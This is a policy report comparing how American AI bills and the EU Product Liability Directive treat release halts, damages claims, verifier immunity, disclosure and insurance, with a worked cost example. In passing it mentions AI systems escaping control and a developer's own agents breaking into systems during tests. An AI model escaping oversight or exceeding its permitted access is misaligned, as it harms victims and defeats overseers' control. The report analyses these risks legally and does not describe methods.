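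Since 2022, medical device law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without seeking approval again. An AI regulator could similarly approve routine changes in advance but require a new review before a developer gave its model more access to other computers. This would work for changes that officials could foresee but would help less with abilities that surprised the developer.

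A model can also become more dangerous without any change by its developer. A customer may connect it to new tools or let several agents work together. The test result officials relied on to approve the model would then overstate its safety.

Publishing the model version and conditions of each test would help others notice when a result was out of date. An insurer could require a new test before covering an updated model. A court could ask whether officials had tested the version that caused the harm, with the same tools and safeguards. If they had not, the approval would be much weaker evidence that the developer had been careful.

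## Liability and insurance terms in AI laws and bills

A law that sets up a review of AI models can preserve, weaken or remove victims' right to sue. American proposals from 2025 and 2026 differ widely on this. They also differ on who can stop a release and how much outsiders would learn from the review.

### Who can stop a model under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. By the end of that month, Trahan was rewriting the bill. Unpassed bills expire when a new Congress meets in January, so the July text was unlikely to become law. Its wording still matters because Trahan had not yet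 published a full replacement.

Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer does not need permission to release a model. It only has to publish a report on the model by the day of release. A company that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the plan. It must register with the Commerce Department too, but this only involves filing a statement and paying a fee.

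The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire an "independent verification organization". This government-licensed private body judges whether the developer's plan and precautions are good enough, reports at least every six months, and recommends corrections. It cannot halt a release, but if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

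The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.

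A provisional order can last up to 45 days and can take effect without warning if the danger is too close to allow it. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and justify the order with evidence. Until then, courts can review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding. A judge can overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful.

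The bill therefore provides the written reasons, deadlines and appeal that were missing in the summer of 2026. But a developer could lose a model for six weeks before a judge looked at the case, while Anthropic lost Fable for less than three weeks. Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to use export controls for other reasons.

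This is a power to withdraw models, not pre-approval, so a developer that released a model under the bill could not tell a court that the government had approved it. The developer could cite a favourable report from its verifier, but that would not settle whether it had been careful. The verifier assesses whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $10 billion in expected benefits and $1 billion in expected catastrophic harm would pass, even if the developer had left out a $20 million safeguard that would have halved the expected harm. A court could still find that omission negligent, because courts assess negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent.

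### What the FRONTIER Act does to damages claims

The bill gives developers no immunity and does not make compliance a defence. Federal and state attorneys general would enforce most of its duties, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The bill does not give victims a right to sue over a violation, but they could cite one as evidence of carelessness in an ordinary negligence case.

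Any threat to damages claims comes from Section 9, which displaces some state law. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. The clause is aimed at frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A savings clause preserves "generally applicable" laws that do not target AI developers.

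Negligence and product-liability law apply to every kind of company, so most damages claims should survive. But the savings clause does not mention damages claims, and in Riegel the Supreme Court treated the duties behind such claims as state "requirements". A developer could therefore argue that some verdicts would impose new obligations on it.

Failure-to-warn claims are the most vulnerable to preemption. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model can break into a common hospital system, but the developer doesn't disclose this. A hospital that would have disconnected the system is attacked and sues. The developer could argue that a verdict would create a new duty to disclose catastrophic risks, and the hospital could answer that the duty to warn already binds all manufacturers. The hospital has the better argument, but winning might take years of appeals. A claim that the developer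 should have built a better safeguard is less vulnerable because safeguards are not among the three areas. Congress could remove most of the doubt by adding a sentence that preserves damages claims under state law.

In June, 203 state legislators signed a letter warning that technology companies would use the preemption clause in an earlier draft to attack state laws in court (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). That draft would have displaced state laws on model development for three years. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, was still criticising a three-year provision in December. The July bill covers fewer subjects, but its preemption has no time limit.

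Section 9 also has a gap that could hurt victims. It bars states from adding obligations, but an immunity law adds none, so a state could protect developers from lawsuits while the federal act was in force.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of her rewrite, which changes Section 9 to "floor preemption". The federal act would override state laws that protect people less than it does and leave stronger ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the full text was still unpublished.

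A floor leaves more room for damages claims than the July clause, since a verdict that requires extra care protects people more. Courts would still have to decide what counts as more protective. For example, a state rule requiring developers to publish their full test results might help both hospitals defend themselves and criminals choose targets. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, wants one harmonised national approach, which a floor would not give companies.

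### Immunity for the verifiers

The July bill grants immunity only to verifiers. If a catastrophic risk from a model they assessed materialises, nobody can sue them for destroyed property or lost business, however careless they were. People who were seriously injured, or representatives of those injured or killed, can sue only for wilful misconduct, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that followed the bill and the department's rules cannot be found to have committed wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a federal law that protects makers of vaccines and drugs in public health emergencies.

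Suppose a verifier earns $20 million a year from a developer and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of being held liable for a $100 billion disaster. Its expected liability is $100 million a year, so a company with enough money to pay would turn the work down. The companies left would have so little to lose that lawsuits would hardly deter them.

The bill relies on the threat of losing their licence to keep verifiers careful. The department must revoke a verifier's licence if models it passed turn out to fall short of the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law, while remaining accountable for real outcomes.

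But each developer chooses its own verifier, which gives verifiers the same incentive to be lenient that may have influenced credit-rating agencies. A verifier could earn fees for years before a rare disaster exposed its mistakes. To limit this, the bill includes rules on conflicts of interest and lets officials order a new assessment to check an old one. These checks would work only if the government had enough skilled staff to notice bad work.

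Because verifiers would be immune, victims' lawyers would concentrate on the developer. That could slightly increase the pressure on developers, especially if the verifier's report showed that the developer had ignored a recommendation.

### What insurers and victims could read

The FRONTIER Act would not require developers to buy insurance. It would give insurers more information than the secret review of 2026, because developers would have to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk and their verifiers' reports, though they could redact trade secrets and details of their safeguards. Officials could challenge a redaction in a verifier's report, but insurers and customers could not.

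Incident reports would stay confidential, but from 2028 the department would give Congress an annual summary that did not name companies. An insurer could learn, for example, that developers had reported 30 serious incidents, but not that one developer was responsible for 25 of them. Under the bill, the government would collect much of the data that CSIS thinks insurers need but withhold the most useful part from them.

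Victims who had sued would be better placed than insurers to obtain the verifiers' files. The government's copies are exempt from public-records requests, but the bill doesn't stop a court from ordering a developer to produce its own copy, which the developer must keep for at least five years. The public would learn about a final emergency order, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish a provisional one.

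ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI safeguards, criticises the bill for giving employees no channel for reporting violations. Such a channel could also matter in lawsuits. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the claim that OpenAI employees saw a credible threat is central to the plaintiffs' argument that the company should have acted.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has been lobbying for its own bill. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, drawing on a Politico report, describes a similar threshold, a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a developer's loss of control over its AI. Independent evaluators would report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The developer could pay the evaluators as long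 as this did not affect their independence.

The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is that a judge would decide whether to halt the model. The department would have to take its evidence to the federal district court in Washington, and no other agency could order a developer to stop a release. This protects developers better against arbitrary orders, but it could be too slow if a model were already spreading dangerous software.

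A judge's involvement could also affect later lawsuits. If the judge found, after a full hearing, that a model posed an imminent danger, a court might not let the developer deny it when victims sued. A refusal to halt the model would not bind victims who had taken no part in the case. It would also be weak evidence about smaller harms, since a model that posed little risk of killing 50 people could still give one patient fatal advice.

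It is not publicly clear how the draft would affect damages claims. Tom's Hardware mentions neither those claims nor insurance. In June, Anthropic published the policy framework on which it based the draft. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic opposed displacing state law unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework, and wanted any displacement to be "surgical". The effect on damages claims would still depend on the wording. A clause that displaced only state disclosure rules would not affect negligence law, but one that displaced every state "requirement" for model safety could block many lawsuits.

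### Offering legal protection as a reward

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the White House on AI, proposed that the government license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Joining would be voluntary. In exchange for joining, a developer would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models, unless it had behaved recklessly or deceitfully.

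Ball's case rests partly on the weaknesses of courts. Judges and juries decide one case at a time, after the harm, and developers struggle to predict what they will require. A specialised body could publish clear standards and revise them as the technology changes. Legal protection would give developers a reason to join voluntarily.

Under this protection, some people would lose their claims without having agreed to anything. If a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital, the hospital could sue only the criminal, who probably couldn't pay. Courts would also have to decide what counts as misuse. If a teenager asked a chatbot about suicide, the developer might call that misuse, while his parents would say the product had failed in ordinary use. The protection would not cover break-ins by a developer's own agents during tests, because no customer would be involved.

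Under California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, private bodies chosen by the state would certify AI models. Early versions of the bill also gave certified developers a legal defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. A certification scheme can exist without such a defence. The FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to use licensed verifiers and offers them no protection in return.

The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, is narrower. It would protect a developer when a doctor, lawyer or other professional used its AI product to serve a client and the product made an error. The developer would have to publish a description of the model and the instructions that govern its behaviour, explain its limits to professionals and keep this information up to date. A developer that acted recklessly or committed deliberate wrongdoing would lose the protection.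 Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will expire in January unless Congress passes it.

Lummis's bill rests on the idea that a professional who understands a tool should take responsibility for using it. That is reasonable if the doctor can recognise the tool's mistakes. A patient could still sue the doctor, who normally has malpractice insurance, and the doctor's insurer could use the published information when deciding which models to allow. But the doctor might have been unable to notice an error that the developer could have prevented cheaply. In that case, the insurer would pay and could not recover the money from the developer.

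Illinois's SB 3444 would have given developers much more protection while requiring much less of them. The protection covered "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. A developer would not have been liable for such a harm if it had published its safety plan and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill. The company argued that the approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology, and it wanted to avoid having different rules in each state. Anthropic opposed the bill.

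Under the threshold, a developer whose carelessness contributed to 90 deaths could owe damages to every family, but one whose carelessness contributed to 110 deaths might owe nothing. The developer would also write its own safety plan, and no outsider would have to judge whether the plan was adequate. This is close to the worst case in the worked example, where there is neither a standard nor liability, except that the developer could still be liable for recklessness.

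Even a developer that can't pay in full for a disaster on that scale has its own assets to lose, which is why liability made the developer in the worked example more careful. This counts against a reply supporters could make, that the immunity gives up little because no developer could pay for such a disaster. The Illinois frontier-safety law in the summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan is a different measure, SB 315.

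Developers may want certainty more than immunity. A legislature can provide some certainty and still allow claims if it publishes a clear minimum standard and tells courts how much weight to give compliance. Weil and Arnold's objection to safe harbours does not apply to this approach.

### Proposals that help people sue

Some lawmakers want a federal AI law to make lawsuits easier. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would let people sue developers for negligence, defective products and broken warranties. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", the victim would not have to show that a better one existed (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*). Courts would also refuse to enforce contract terms that unreasonably limited liability. For example, a hospital whose contract capped damages at the past year's fees could recover more than that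 from a developer.

Blackburn's draft would preempt certain state AI rules but create new federal claims against developers, so preemption does not necessarily prevent victims from suing. In October a House Democrat circulated another draft meant to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. A person who suffers harm must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

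Under the directive, if a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the manufacturer has to prove otherwise. The same presumption applies if the manufacturer refuses to obey a court order to hand over evidence. A manufacturer that follows the rules does not get a presumption that its product was not defective. Compliance is a defence only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect.

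Under the directive, a manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears after release if it still controls the software, including when it fails to supply a necessary security update. It can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the victim, and its liability isn't reduced because a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage. These rules are almost the opposite of Ball's exchange, although a claimant would still have to show that a model that helped a criminal was defective.

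But the directive leaves out many likely victims of frontier AI. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property they use only for work. A patient injured when hackers shut down a hospital might have a case, but neither the hospital nor a company in Hugging Face's position could use the directive to recover its own losses. It is also unsettled whether EU law's duties for developers of general-purpose models count as product safety requirements. If they don't, breaching them would not trigger the presumption.

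The table compares the main texts. None of them is known to require developers to buy insurance.

| Text | Who can stop a release | What compliance does to damages claims | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | No defence for developers; some doubt about claims over warnings | Risk assessments and verifiers' reports, with redactions |
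| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Not publicly clear | Summaries of test results, under the June framework |
| Ball's proposal | No new power | Blocks claims over customers' misuse | The certifiers' standards |
| SB 813, early versions | No new power | Gives certified developers a defence | Depends on the certifier |
| RISE Act | No new power | Blocks many claims over professional use | Model descriptions and instructions |
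| SB 3444 | No new power | Blocks most claims over the largest disasters | Safety plans and transparency reports |
| EU directive | No new power | No general defence; a breach can help the claimant | Evidence that courts order companies to disclose |

In these American texts, offers of legal protection come with weak public control over releases. The FRONTIER Act can force the largest developers to accept verification, so it doesn't need to reward them for it. A legislature that made approval compulsory likewise could not justify immunity as an incentive to join, because developers would have to join anyway. It would need another reason for immunity, such as keeping useful models on the market.

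### Choosing a liability rule for an approval system

A legislature could make approval a minimum requirement, so that developers must meet the standard and remain fully liable. In the worked example, an $8 million standard then doesn't lower the developer's spending, because fear of lawsuits still makes it spend $13.1 million. But fear of unpredictable juries may keep some useful models off the market. The statute should also say expressly that approval does not bar damages claims.

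A rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care gives developers more certainty and still leaves victims a way to win. It helps defend against negligence claims, but not claims that the product was defective unless the statute extends it to them. A victim who can't see the test results will find the presumption much harder to rebut. The legislature could limit the harm by applying the presumption only to the version and risks that officials tested, and by withdrawing it from a developer that hid evidence or ignored a danger it discovered later.

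Full immunity makes sense only if officials know enough to set a high standard and can revise it quickly enough, and if victims have a fund like the one for vaccine injuries. The reviews of 2026 fell far short of these conditions.

Finally, a government could approve a model only if its developer has insurance. Suppose the developer in the worked example has to buy $20 billion of cover, roughly what Trout thinks a company can obtain. If a court held it liable for a $100 billion disaster, the insurer would pay $20 billion and the developer would still lose its own $40 billion.

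If the insurer can see how careful the developer is and sets the premium to match, the developer minimises x + 300/(1 + x), in millions of dollars, where x is its spending on care. It spends about $16.3 million, and expected harm falls from $71 million to about $58 million. If the insurer charges every developer the same premium, spending on care stays at $13.1 million, although victims can collect more. If the developer had immunity, the insurer would have no claims to pay, and the developer would spend only the required $8 million.

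An insurance requirement would also let insurers block a release that officials thought safe, because a developer could not launch a model that no insurer would cover. That could be useful when the insurer had found a real danger, but insurers may also refuse because they can't judge the risk. Small developers would probably find cover hardest to get. A legislature that wanted this check would have to decide what happens when insurers refuse. It could let the developer appeal to the regulator or deposit its own money instead. If the government sold the missing cover itself, it would need to charge riskier developers more, which the state fuel-tank funds failed to do.
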